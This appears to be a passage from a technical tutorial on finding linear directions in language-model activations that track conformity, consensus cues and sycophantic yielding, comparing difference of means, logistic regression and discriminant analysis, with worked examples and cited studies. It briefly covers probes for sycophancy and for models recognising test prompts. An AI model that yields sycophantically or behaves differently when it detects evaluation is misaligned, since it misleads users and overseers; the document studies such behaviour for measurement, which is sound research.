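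> yielding effect + 0.5 × (average history activation − average mathematics activation)

The second term disappears if the researcher subtracts one class from the other within each question and then averages the differences. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* uses this method. The method only works for questions on which the model both yielded and held firm, which left 48 of 90 questions for Qwen and 40 of 84 for Llama. For a cue direction, the researcher can keep every question, because each one can go in both classes.

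*How Language Models Choose Sides* shows how much a probe could gain from such differences. A classifier given only the type of conflicting instruction and a few other prompt features predicted with a balanced accuracy of 0.80 which instruction Llama-3.1-8B would follow. The best activation probe reached 0.97, which is 47 points above chance but only 17 points above that classifier.

The direction can also encode the wording of the cue. In Qwen, the directions for the four styles of objection had cosine similarities between 0.66 and 0.88 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), so a direction computed from one style would only partly match one computed from another. To reduce this dependence, researchers can write several versions of the cue, compute the direction from some of them, and test it on the others. For example, a direction computed from scripted peers' answers should also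 respond to "Most people say it is King's College".

The versions should vary one feature at a time where possible. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) uses four versions of a peer's message that all contain the same numerical estimate. The plain version has 7 words, the confident one 15, the unsure one 19 and the wordy but neutral one 21. If the unsure and wordy versions affect a model differently, length is an unlikely explanation. *SyPS* (2026) describes a smaller check of this kind for prompts that affect sycophancy. The check uses two paraphrases of each of three cues to test whether the original effect keeps its sign.

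If the group usually picks option A in multiple-choice questions, a probe may learn to detect the letter A instead of consensus. Bito and colleagues avoided this kind of bias by running every vote with apples and bananas swapped. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares a direction for sycophancy with a second one from 300 questions with balanced answer letters. The two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.89 in every model version, so the letters probably contributed little to the first.

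The researcher also has to decide whether the prompt should include the model's own baseline answer. Hu and Qu include it, but Hussain and Nielbo's template does not. If the prompt includes it, a probe might detect that two answers in the text conflict, which could happen without any group. *Silent Dissent* (2026) tests the related question of whether a model's representation of its original premise under a unanimous majority depends on seeing its own earlier answer. Both classes need to use the same format.

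### Truth and endorsement

For a match direction, the most serious confound is truth, because the peers in most conformity experiments are always wrong. The researcher can remove it by crossing truth with endorsement, so that true and false statements are equally likely to have the group's endorsement:

| | Group endorsed the statement | Group did not endorse the statement |
|---|---|---|
| **Statement is true** | Peers choose Peterhouse; the statement names Peterhouse | Peers choose King's College; the statement names Peterhouse |
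| **Statement is false** | Peers choose King's College; the statement names King's College | Peers choose Peterhouse; the statement names King's College |

An experiment with only wrong majorities fills the top right and bottom left cells. Let *e* be 1 if the group endorsed the statement and 0 otherwise, and let *t* be 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. In both cells, *e* = 1 − *t*, so "endorsed by the group" and "false" are the same label. No amount of data from these cells can show which one a probe has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes the same problem in probes for truth and calls it perfect aliasing.

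The effect on the direction is easy to calculate in a simple model. Suppose that truth adds a vector **T** to the average activation and endorsement adds a vector **E**. Subtracting the average for statements that the group did not endorse from the average for those it did gives:

| Trials | Resulting direction |
|---|---|
| Wrong majorities only | **E** − **T** |
| Correct majorities only | **E** + **T** |
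| All four cells equally | **E** |

If **T** is three times as long as **E** and at right angles to it, the direction computed from trials with wrong majorities has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with falsehood but only 0.32 with endorsement. It would appear to track consensus on any new trials where the peers were wrong, but fail on trials where they were right.

The directions for truth and endorsement can be nearly orthogonal in practice. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), models played characters from other historical periods, and a probe that separated what people of the period believed from what they thought false was nearly orthogonal to a truth probe. Being believed in a given period is similar to, though not the same as, being endorsed by four peers in a prompt.

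Kumar and Chopra's authority direction comes from a similar design with a single source. Each question appears with no source (N), with a verified source endorsing the correct answer (C), and with the same source endorsing the wrong answer (W). The C and W prompts contain the same words, with the two answers swapped. If μ is the average activation under each condition, the direction before scaling to length one is:

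> (μ<sub>C</sub> − μ<sub>N</sub>) + (μ<sub>W</sub> − μ<sub>N</sub>)

Correct and wrong endorsements count equally, so endorsement is not tied to falsehood in the direction. But both kinds are compared with prompts that have no source, so this direction is a counterpart of the cue direction. A match direction would also need statements that the source rejected.

Even when truth is balanced, the true statement is also the one that agrees with the model's baseline answer on every question the model answers correctly on its own. Separating truth from agreement with the baseline requires questions that the model gets wrong on its own, which studies of conformity usually discard.

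The cue may also change what the model represents as true. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), earlier work on dialogues between two models found that one partner's assertion could shift the other's linear representation of whether a claim was true. If the cue has a similar effect, **E** would point partly along **T** even with all four cells filled. This overlap would come from the model itself, whereas the overlap that appears when every majority is wrong comes from the choice of trials. The researcher can investigate it by computing **E** separately for true and false statements and comparing the results.

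### Token position and layer

Researchers usually record the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token's activation can reflect the whole question and cue. In a chat model, this token is usually part of the fixed formatting before the answer, so it is the same in every trial. For a match direction, the corresponding position is the end of the statement.

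*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that activations just before the answer predicted whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would agree or disagree on new topics, with an AUROC of 0.81 at layer 8. But activations at this position don't capture anything the model computes later, while generating its response. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) tested probes for sycophancy on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The probes were only 55 to 68 per cent accurate at the last token of the prompt, and 8 to 18 points more accurate at a later passage of reasoning where the sycophancy appeared. For such models, failure to find a yielding direction at the last prompt token may only mean that the answer has not yet been determined.

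The information may also be at an earlier token. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that last-token probes distinguished test prompts from other prompts in five models. In a sixth, Nemotron3-49B, they did so only in the first few layers, so the researchers also averaged the probe score over all the prompt's tokens. Averaging can recover information from earlier tokens, but it also brings back the differences in wording between the two prompts.

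Kumar and Chopra chose a different position for each model, such as the start of the endorsement in OLMo-3.1-32B and the endorsed answer in Qwen3.5-27B. In four of their five models, probes reached an AUROC of 1.0 at several nearby layers and positions, so AUROC alone did not determine a single best place to read activations.

Some researchers add an answer to the prompt and record the activation at that answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* and *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describe recording it at the token for the option letter, such as the A in "Answer: (A)". This makes it easy to compare a sycophantic answer with an honest one. But the model might not have given the added answer itself, so this position is a poor choice for finding a yielding direction.

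Recording activations at a single position will probably miss something. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) compares two directions for changing sycophancy, one taken from the prompt and one from the response. The prompt direction closed 54.5 per cent of the gap between sycophantic and non-sycophantic behaviour, the response direction closed 21.0 per cent, and both together closed 74.9 per cent. The two interventions also differed in layer and method, so position may not explain all of the difference between their results.

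The choice of layer involves a similar trade-off, because early layers mostly reflect the wording of the prompt and the last layers mostly prepare the next token. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained probes to tell Republican from Democratic tweets in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in layers 0 to 4, passed 0.92 by layer 14 and rose to 0.945 by the end. She chose layer 18 for steering because the direction was stable by then and enough layers remained for a change to affect the output.

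A layer that works for political affiliation is only a starting point, because consensus directions may behave differently. Bito and colleagues compared two directions in Llama-3.1-70B, one for a named rather than a secret ballot and one for informed rather than uninformed peers. The cosine similarity between them was negative up to about layer 25 and rose sharply in the last five layers, which the researchers attribute to shared processing of the output. Looking only at the last layers would therefore have made the two directions seem more alike than they were earlier in the model.

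It therefore makes sense to record every layer. The model computes them all anyway, and the researcher can choose among them later, using questions set aside for that purpose. The residual stream may still be the wrong place to look, because it combines the outputs of many components. A signal that is clear in a few attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention, may be hard to find in the total. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compares the residual stream with the separate outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer.

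### Recording and storage

To record a trial, the researcher runs the prompt through the model once and copies the residual stream at the chosen token after each layer. This doesn't require the model to generate any text, but the answer is still needed for the yielding label. With the four cells of truth and endorsement, 2,500 questions produce 10,000 trials. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, stored at 2 bytes per number, one position needs:

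> 10,000 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 2,621,440,000 bytes, or about 2.6 GB

This fits easily on a laptop. Saving every token of a 150-token prompt would take about 393 GB, so it helps to choose a few positions in advance. For Tam's 190,491 tweets in a model of the same dimensions, the formula gives 49.9 GB for the last-token activations, and she reports about 50 GB. The full set of activations took up about 6.6 TB.

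The researcher needs the individual activations to fit a logistic regression, recompute the direction with some questions left out, or correct a label later. A difference of means alone needs only a running total for each class, which would take up less than a megabyte. Each activation needs to be saved with its question, cue wording, truth and endorsement labels, and baseline and final answers.

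### A worked case in two small models

An unreviewed forum post from 2026 describes a small study that applies this stage of the method to social pressure. The study tests only the cue direction. Its author wrote 50 pairs of prompts by hand, covering about 15 topics. One prompt in each pair asked a plain question about a decision or claim. The other added an endorsement from one of about eight sources, including teachers, relatives, a peer group and community consensus.

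The models were GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, and Pythia-160M, with 160 million. The author recorded the residual stream at the last token in every layer, as a vector of 768 numbers, and trained a logistic regression for each layer. In GPT-2 Small, the probes identified which prompts contained an endorsement with 80 to 97 per cent accuracy on prompts left out of training. When the author shuffled the labels, accuracy was 46 to 64 per cent.

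To check for effects of wording, the author wrote 50 decoys that mentioned the same people without any endorsement, such as "I have an uncle who became a doctor". Probes in layers 0 to 4 classified 56 to 84 per cent of these as pressure. In layers 7 to 11 the figure was 46 to 54 per cent, so mentioning the person apparently still had a considerable effect. A probe that responded only to endorsement would classify almost all the decoys as neutral, and on ordinary prompts these probes made mistakes at most 20 per cent of the time. The author reads the result too generously, as close to chance and a sign that these layers were not just detecting the person.

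The probes also worked on new topics. When the author grouped the topics into nine clusters and held out one at a time for testing, average accuracy ranged from 83 per cent in layer 2 to 96 per cent in layers 7 and 8. The layer 0 probe reached 92 per cent, although it had misclassified 84 per cent of the decoys. This generalisation is therefore weak evidence against a wording effect, since words such as "said" can appear with any topic.

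Another control used the 15 pairs for which GPT-2 Small produced the most similar text with and without pressure. Probes trained on the other 35 pairs were 87 to 97 per cent accurate on these. This might suggest that the activations reflect pressure even when the output doesn't change, but the author acknowledges a weakness: much of the similar text was repetition of phrases like "I'm not sure", because neither model was trained to answer questions.

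In Pythia-160M, the probes' accuracy was 70 to 97 per cent. With shuffled labels, it was 40 to 50 per cent in most layers but 80 per cent in layer 1, which the author could not explain. With about 15 test prompts, guessing would score at least 80 per cent in any given layer nearly 2 per cent of the time, so one such score among a dozen layers may well be luck.

The prompts with pressure contained added text, but the study had no control prompts with neutral text of equal length or with the same endorsement attributed to no one. The author also did not test the probes on wordings they had not been trained on. Consensus was only one of several sources of endorsement in the prompts, so the probes may have learned a general direction for endorsement rather than one specific to consensus.

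## Computing the direction: difference of means and logistic regression

A researcher can compute a direction from the stored activations and labels by difference of means or by logistic regression. The two methods can produce almost identical directions from the same trials, or directions almost at right angles.

### Difference of means

If μ<sub>1</sub> is the average activation of the trials in class 1 and μ<sub>0</sub> is the average in class 0, the direction is:

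> v = (μ<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>0</sub>) / ‖μ<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>0</sub>‖

The bars stand for a vector's length. For a cue direction, class 1 contains the trials with a consensus cue. Suppose two questions each appear once without the cue and once with it:

| Question | Without the cue | With the cue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0.5, 0) | (3, 0.5, 4) | (2, 0, 4) |
| Second | (0, 1.5, 0) | (4, 1.5, 4) | (4, 0, 4) |
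| Average | (0.5, 1, 0) | (3.5, 1, 4) | (3, 0, 4) |

The average difference has length 5, and dividing it by 5 gives (0.6, 0, 0.8), the cue direction from the earlier example. The two questions differ in their second entry, but each question appears in both classes, so this difference cancels.

The difference of means has no settings to choose. Its statistical error comes only from averaging a limited number of trials, but that error adds up over all the entries of the activation vector. Suppose each of 1,536 entries varies independently within a class, with a variance of 1, and the true difference between the classes has length 5. With 100 trials per class, the error has a typical length of √(1,536 × 2/100), or about 5.5, and the computed direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.67 with the true one. With 1,000 trials per class, the similarity rises to about 0.94.

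The entries of real activations are correlated, so tests on a real model are a better guide. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed differences of means for 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat. He compared directions from small samples with the direction from all 500 pairs in a set. For most sets, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. These figures are somewhat inflated because each sample was part of the 500 pairs.

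When the prompts instead contained an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, with no answer appended, ten pairs were enough to pass 0.95 for most sets. This is probably largely because the instructions repeat the same wording. A cue direction computed from a single wording should also stabilise quickly, but that would not show that it represents consensus rather than the wording.

### Matched differences

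The matched version first computes a difference for each question *q* and then averages these over all *Q* questions:

> d<sub>q</sub> = (average activation for q in class 1) − (average activation for q in class 0)
>
> v = (d<sub>1</sub> + … + d<sub>Q</sub>) / Q, divided by its length

If every question appears once in each class, as in the table above, this gives the same direction as before. The two versions differ when some questions appear more often in one class, which is normal for a yielding direction. In the earlier example of history and mathematics questions, the plain difference was the yielding effect plus half the difference between the topics. If yielding adds (0, 1) and history differs from mathematics by (4, 0), the plain difference is (2, 1), which points mostly along the topic difference. The matched difference is (0, 1), and the cosine similarity between the two is only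 0.45.

Matching removes features that stay the same across a question's trials, but not those that vary with the label within a question. If the model yields more often to one wording of the cue, the matched direction still includes part of the difference between wordings. The researcher can reduce this effect by comparing trials with the same wording or by balancing the wordings across the two classes.

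Equal weighting also gives a question with a single yielding trial as much influence as one with ten. If the trials are equally noisy, weighting each question by n<sub>1</sub>n<sub>0</sub>/(n<sub>1</sub> + n<sub>0</sub>) gives a more precise average, where n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>0</sub> are its numbers of trials in the two classes. This weight is 0.5 for a question with one trial in each class and 5 for a question with ten in each. However, a few questions with many trials in both classes can then dominate the direction.

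The separate differences also help to show whether a single direction describes all the questions. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) computes such differences between conversations in which a model has answered Yes and conversations in which it has answered No to the same question. It averages them into a shared direction *g*, then splits each difference into two parts:

> d<sub>q</sub> = (d<sub>q</sub> · g) g + remainder

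The first part lies along the shared direction, and the remainder is specific to the question. In one analysis, the study computes *g* only from questions in other subject areas. Otherwise each difference would contribute to the direction it is measured against, and the shared part would look too large.

In Braun's results, most of the change in activation for a typical question lay outside the shared direction. In the sets where the direction changed the model's answers most effectively, a typical difference for one question was about twice as long as the average of all the differences. In the least effective sets, it was more than four times as long. If all the differences had the same length, these ratios would correspond to average cosine similarities with the shared direction of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. Both are well above the 0.04 that 500 unrelated differences would produce, so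 the differences in each set did have something in common.

### Logistic regression

A logistic probe turns an activation *h* into a probability that the trial belongs to class 1:

> p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(w·h + b)</sup>)

The vector *w* contains one weight for each entry, and *b* is a single number, the intercept. The direction is *w* divided by its length. To find *w* and *b*, a computer minimises a loss over the *n* training trials, where *y* is 1 for trials in class 1 and 0 for the rest:

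> loss = −(1/n) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + (λ/2) ‖w‖²

The sum is the cross-entropy, which is low when the probabilities match the labels. A class 1 trial adds 0.11 to the sum if its predicted probability of class 1 is 0.9, and 2.30 if that probability is 0.1. The last term penalizes large weights, and the researcher chooses its strength, λ.

The intercept *b* sets the cut-off, because a trial has a probability above 0.5 when w·h + b is positive. Changing *b* moves the boundary without changing the direction or the order of the scores. The intercept also adjusts for unequal classes. If 90 per cent of the training trials have the cue, *b* is about 2.2 higher than it would be with balanced classes, because log(90/10) = 2.2. The penalty normally excludes the intercept, since there is no reason to prefer a boundary near zero. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without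 Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes this fitted boundary as the main advantage of logistic regression over the difference of means, and uses it to decide which tokens need steering.

The penalty is essential when an activation has more entries than there are trials. A weighted sum can then almost always separate the training trials perfectly, and once it does, doubling the weights and the intercept reduces the loss without changing any classification. For example, a correctly classified trial with a score of 2 adds 0.127 to the cross-entropy sum, but only 0.018 after one doubling and 0.0003 after two. Without a penalty, the weights would therefore keep growing, and the fitted direction would depend partly on when the optimizer stopped.

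The penalty also changes where the probe points. At the minimum of the loss, the weights satisfy:

> w = (1/λn) Σ (y − p) h

Each trial's activation therefore counts in proportion to the error in its predicted probability. If the penalty is very strong, the weights are close to zero and every trial has nearly the same predicted probability, which is the share of trials in class 1. Substituting that share for *p* makes the sum proportional to μ<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>0</sub>, so the probe points along the difference of means.

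If the penalty is very weak and the classes are separable, trials far from the boundary have almost no error, so the direction depends on the few trials nearest the boundary. It approaches the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the two classes. A logistic probe's direction can therefore lie almost anywhere between this one and the one a very strong penalty produces, and it is hard to interpret unless the researcher reports the penalty.

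The same λ can also be strong in one model and weak in another, because its effect depends on the scale of the activations. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reports an average variance per entry of about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B, so a given λ would restrict a probe at least 400,000 times more in the Llama model. One solution is to divide each entry by its standard deviation in the training trials before fitting. The researcher must then divide each fitted weight by the same standard deviation to get a direction for the original activations.

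Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation. They split the training data into, say, five parts, fit the probe on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat this for each part and several values of λ. All trials of a question should stay in the same part, or the probe can score well by using features specific to that question.

Logistic regression has no exact equivalent of the matched difference, but the researcher can subtract each question's average activation from all its trials before fitting. If there are enough trials, the researcher can also fit separate probes and average their directions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* fitted one probe for each of four types of conflicting instruction, and the average direction steered better than any of the four individual directions or the direction from a single probe fitted to all the trials.

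*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* preferred logistic probes to differences of means. It argued that a probe's accuracy on new trials suggests where in the model to intervene, whereas a difference of means is informative only after an intervention. This is a weak reason, since a researcher can measure the accuracy of a difference of means on new trials just as easily.

### Why the directions differ

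A logistic probe can use an entry whose average is the same in both classes to cancel noise in an entry whose average differs. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first rises with both the consensus cue and the formality of the question, while the second rises only with formality. The average activation is (0, 0) without the cue and (1, 0) with it. Within each class, both entries have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8.

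The difference of means is (1, 0), so each question's score is its first entry. A formal question without the cue, at (0.8, 1), scores higher than an informal question with it, at (0.2, −1), because formality raises the first entry. A better score would subtract some of the second entry to correct for formality.

The best amount to subtract follows from the shape of the classes. If both are Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction) with the same covariance matrix Σ, the logarithm of how much likelier an activation is in class 1 than in class 0 is:

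> −½ (h − μ<sub>1</sub>)ᵀ Σ<sup>−1</sup> (h − μ<sub>1</sub>) + ½ (h − μ<sub>0</sub>)ᵀ Σ<sup>−1</sup> (h − μ<sub>0</sub>)

The terms that are quadratic in *h* are the same for both classes and cancel, which leaves:

> (μ<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>0</sub>)ᵀ Σ<sup>−1</sup> h + constant

This is a weighted sum with weights Σ<sup>−1</sup>(μ<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>0</sub>), and no other score separates the classes better. It has the same form as w·h + b, so logistic regression finds the same direction if it has unlimited data and no penalty. Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove this in *The Geometry of Truth*. Computing the direction from this formula instead of fitting it is called linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936.

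In the example, the calculation is:

> Σ = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1]
>
> Σ<sup>−1</sup> = (1/0.36) × [1, −0.8; −0.8, 1]
>
> Σ<sup>−1</sup>(1, 0) = (2.78, −2.22)

Scaled to length one, the direction is (0.78, −0.62), and its cosine similarity with the difference of means is 0.78. The informal question with the cue now scores 0.78 and the formal question without it scores 0, which is the correct order.

The gap between the class averages is smaller along this direction, 0.78 instead of 1, but the standard deviation within each class falls further, from 1 to 0.47. The separation *d*′, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation, therefore rises from 1 to 1.67. For Gaussian scores, the AUROC is Φ(*d*′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so it rises from 0.76 to 0.88.

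The better classifier is harder to interpret because it has a weight of −0.62 on the second entry, which the cue does not affect. Someone who read its direction as a description of consensus would wrongly conclude that the cue makes the activation less formal. Adding this direction to an activation would also change its formality. Adding the difference of means, (1, 0), would move the average trial without the cue exactly onto the average trial with it, so the difference of means is often the better candidate for steering.

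Multiplying the discriminant direction by the covariance recovers the direction of the difference of means. In the example, Σ(0.78, −0.62) is (0.28, 0), which points along (1, 0). *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* takes this relationship from work on brain imaging, where researchers also have to interpret a classifier's weights.

The difference of means also has an advantage for removing information. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Belrose and colleagues which implies that, if two classes have the same average activation, no linear probe can predict the class better than a constant guess. Removing the part of every activation that lies along the difference of means makes the averages equal. If the part along (0.78, −0.62) were removed instead, the averages in the example would still differ by (0.39, 0.49), and a new probe could reach an AUROC of about 0.63.

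The difference of means includes every confound that differs between the classes. If the trials with the cue were also longer, and length raised the second entry by 1 on average, the difference would be (1, 1), half of which comes from length. Logistic regression also picks up confounds and can give them more weight. Suppose the entries are uncorrelated and the second has a variance of 0.01 instead of 1 within each class, because length barely varies there. The formula then gives weights of 1 and 100, so the direction is almost entirely length. Fixed differences in wording also vary little within each class, so a logistic probe is especially vulnerable to poorly matched prompts.

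### Estimating the covariance

The example assumed that Σ was known. For activations with 1,536 entries, a researcher would have to estimate about 1.18 million variances and covariances from perhaps a few hundred trials. With so few trials, the estimated matrix has no inverse. Some directions show no variation within either class because there are too few trials, not because there is no noise in those directions.

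The usual remedy is to add a constant λ to each variance before inverting the matrix, which gives weights of (Σ + λI)<sup>−1</sup>(μ<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>0</sub>), where *I* is the identity matrix. This λ has a role similar to that of the penalty in logistic regression. In the two-entry example, it produces:

| λ | Direction | Gap between averages | Standard deviation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
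| 0 | (0.78, −0.62) | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| 1 | (0.93, −0.37) | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 10 | (1.00, −0.07) | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Infinite | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

A λ of 0 is best here only because the covariance is exact. With an estimated covariance, some intermediate value usually works better on new trials.

A simpler compromise ignores the correlations between entries. *Don't Ask* (2026) divides each entry of the difference of means by that entry's variance, averaged over the two classes, and then scales the vector to length one. This requires only one variance per entry, which suits the paper's small samples of 20 to 24 questions. The study found this step necessary for Gemma 3, where a few entries with very large variance would otherwise dominate the direction. But the method can't cancel noise that entries share. In the two-entry example, both variances are 1, so it would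 give the same direction as the difference of means.

### Marks and Tegmark's comparison

Marks and Tegmark's experiments on truth are the main source of the view that the difference of means is less accurate but closer to what the model uses. They recorded activations for simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They then tested each probe on other kinds of statement, including translations and comparisons of numbers.

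The difference of means was less accurate than logistic regression in the smallest model and about as accurate in the two larger ones. Marks and Tegmark applied the covariance correction only when the training and test statements came from the same set. Otherwise they used the plain difference, because noise that is correlated in one set may not be correlated in another.

They also tested whether each direction could change the model's judgement. A prompt gave two labelled examples and a new statement about a Spanish word, and the model had to continue with TRUE or FALSE. The researchers added the direction to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one. An effect of 0 means that the judgement did not change. An effect of 1 means that the model treated false statements like true ones, or the reverse. The results for directions computed from statements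 about cities were:

| Model | Change | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | False to true | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | True to false | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | False to true | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | True to false | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Marks and Tegmark report that the difference of means had the largest effect in seven of eight conditions. Most of its advantage was in the 13-billion-parameter model. In the largest model, the two methods were much closer, and logistic regression was sometimes better.

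The way they scaled the directions probably explains part of the gap. They made each direction just long enough to move the average false statement to the average true statement's score on that probe. For a logistic direction, this length is the distance between the averages multiplied by the direction's cosine similarity with the difference of means, so a cosine similarity of 0.4 would make the push only 40 per cent as long as the difference-of-means push. The logistic push had less effect, but the comparison doesn't show how much of this was due to its direction rather than its length.

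A direction can change a model's answers without representing the concept in its label. Marks and Tegmark also computed a difference of means from text unrelated to truth, in which the last token was either the most likely continuation or an unlikely one. In the 13-billion-parameter model, this direction still had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 on judgements of truth, while the direction from logistic regression had effects of 0.05 and 0.08. They suggest this may be because likely and true statements were strongly correlated in their test set.

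Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, so they could not distinguish a direction for "true" from one for "commonly believed".

### Later tests

Results from 2025 and 2026 show that the two methods can agree closely or hardly at all. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compared them for compassion and honesty, and *How Language Models Choose Sides* did so for whether a model follows the system's instruction or the user's. The average cosine similarities across layers were:

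| Classes | Model | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion | Llama | 0.99 |
| Compassion | Qwen | 0.98 |
| Honesty | Llama | 0.94 |
| Honesty | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Which instruction the model follows | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07 |

The study of compassion and honesty attributes the lowest of its four figures to greater overlap between the classes, which rotates the logistic boundary. The same explanation could apply to the conflicting instructions. Those trials combined 41 types of conflict, so they varied widely within each class. The difference of means was only 81 per cent accurate at its best layer, while logistic regression reached 92 per cent and the covariance-corrected difference 97 per cent. The directions from the latter two methods had an average cosine similarity of only 0.30, so high accuracy does not identify a single direction.

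For consensus, the two methods will probably give more similar results for a cue direction, where the texts differ clearly, than for a yielding direction, where the label depends on the model's answer, but nobody appears to have tested this.

The difference of means can also lose much more accuracy than Marks and Tegmark found. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* varied λ in the covariance formula for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. On new texts, the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 when λ was close to the average variance per entry, but only 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference of means. One likely reason is that Marks and Tegmark's statements varied in little besides truth, while the newer study used real reviews and more varied questions, so it had more noise to cancel.

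These results are for the covariance formula, not for fitted logistic probes. The more accurate direction also isn't necessarily better for other purposes, since steering worked best with a direction closer to the difference of means. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the difference of means steered better than linear discriminant analysis, and suggests there were too few samples to estimate the covariance reliably.

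A comparison in Braun's thesis makes logistic regression look better than it should. In the sets that were hardest to steer, the two classes overlapped heavily along the difference of means but barely along the logistic and discriminant directions. However, Braun plotted the same 1,000 activations he had used to fit these directions. With so few activations and several thousand entries in each, logistic regression and discriminant analysis can be expected to separate the classes almost perfectly on the data they were fitted to.

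### Principal components of paired differences

A variant replaces the average of the paired differences with their first principal component. This is the unit vector *u* that maximizes the sum of the squared projections (u · d<sub>q</sub>)². *Representation Engineering* (Zou et al., 2023) uses a method of this kind. Squaring removes the sign, so the method works even if the researcher doesn't know which trial in each pair belongs to which class. But −*u* gives the same sum as *u*, so the researcher needs some labelled trials to choose between them.

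The method fails when the differences vary more along another feature than they consistently change along the feature of interest. Suppose four questions have the differences (1, 3), (1, −3), (1, 3) and (1, −3). Every difference has a first entry of 1, and the average is (1, 0). But the squares of the first entries add up to 4 and those of the second entries to 36, so the first principal component is (0, 1), at right angles to the shared change.

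Standard software can cause a second failure because it subtracts the average before computing the principal components. For paired differences, that average is the signal the researcher wants. The researcher can turn this step off or reverse the sign of a random half of the differences, which makes their average close to zero.

Marks and Tegmark saw a similar failure in the principal components of activations. When they recorded at the last word of a statement instead of the full stop, the top components sometimes grouped true and false statements together by that word, such as all those ending in "China". When they used number comparisons with values down to one, the top components mostly reflected the size of the numbers. Truth appeared in the top two components only when the statements varied in little else. Consensus prompts that cover many topics are unlikely to meet that condition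 unless the researcher first subtracts the activations within each question.

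## Storing the direction and scoring new trials

Once a researcher has a direction, they can score a new trial with one dot product between the direction and the trial's activation. The score is meaningful only if that activation comes from the same model, layer and token position as the training activations. The direction vector doesn't contain this information, so the researcher has to save it separately.

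### The stored record

For a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, a direction takes up 16 KB when stored at 4 bytes per number. Directions for all 32 layers take up about 0.5 MB. The table shows an example record for a cue direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with invented numbers.

| Field | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | 4,096 numbers, scaled to length one | There is nothing to score with |
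| Original length | 5.0 | Nobody can recover the size of the difference, or a logistic probe's probabilities |
| Intercept | None (difference of means) | A logistic probe loses its cut-off |
| Layer and read-out point | Residual stream after the 14th layer | A later user may read a neighbouring layer or another component |
| Token position | Last token of the prompt, including chat formatting | Differences between conditions may disappear |
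| Model | Exact name, revision and numerical precision | The vector may run on another model and give meaningless scores |
| Prompt template | Full text for both classes | A change of format may shift every score |
| Training scores | No cue: mean 0.3, standard deviation 0.8. Cue: mean 5.3, standard deviation 1.1 | A score of 4 could be high or low |
| Sign | Higher means that the cue is present | An AUROC of 0.9 may turn into 0.1 |
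| Label | Consensus cue, or neutral text of equal length | Someone may mistake a cue direction for a yielding direction |

Scoring new trials with a logistic probe requires the original length of the weight vector, because the intercept only works with the unscaled weights. Suppose the weights have length 2 and the intercept is −6. A trial with a projection of 3.5 has a total of 2 × 3.5 − 6 = 1, which gives a probability of 0.73. If someone uses the unit-length vector with the same intercept, the total is −2.5 and the probability falls to 0.08.

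A layer number can be ambiguous. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) numbers the 28 layers of Qwen 2.5-7B from 1, while *Silent Dissent* numbers layers from 0. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) lists 33 read-out points for a 32-layer model because it includes the vector that enters the first layer. A layer number also doesn't identify which component was read. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) fitted a separate probe to each attention head's output, before any layer normalisation (a step that rescales the vector). Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so "layer 16" could refer to any of 32 heads.

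Kumarappan and Mujoo's work on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows how changing the token position can affect scoring. They asked 400 multiple-choice questions and added other models' arguments for a wrong answer. At layer 25, they stored the average activation for each answer letter from prompts without these arguments. They counted a trial as yielding if its activation was closer to the wrong answer's average than to the correct one's. Their prompts ended with "The correct answer is (", and they recorded the activation at that point. The share of trials counted as yielding ranged from 10 to 100 per cent across 16 versions of the prompt.

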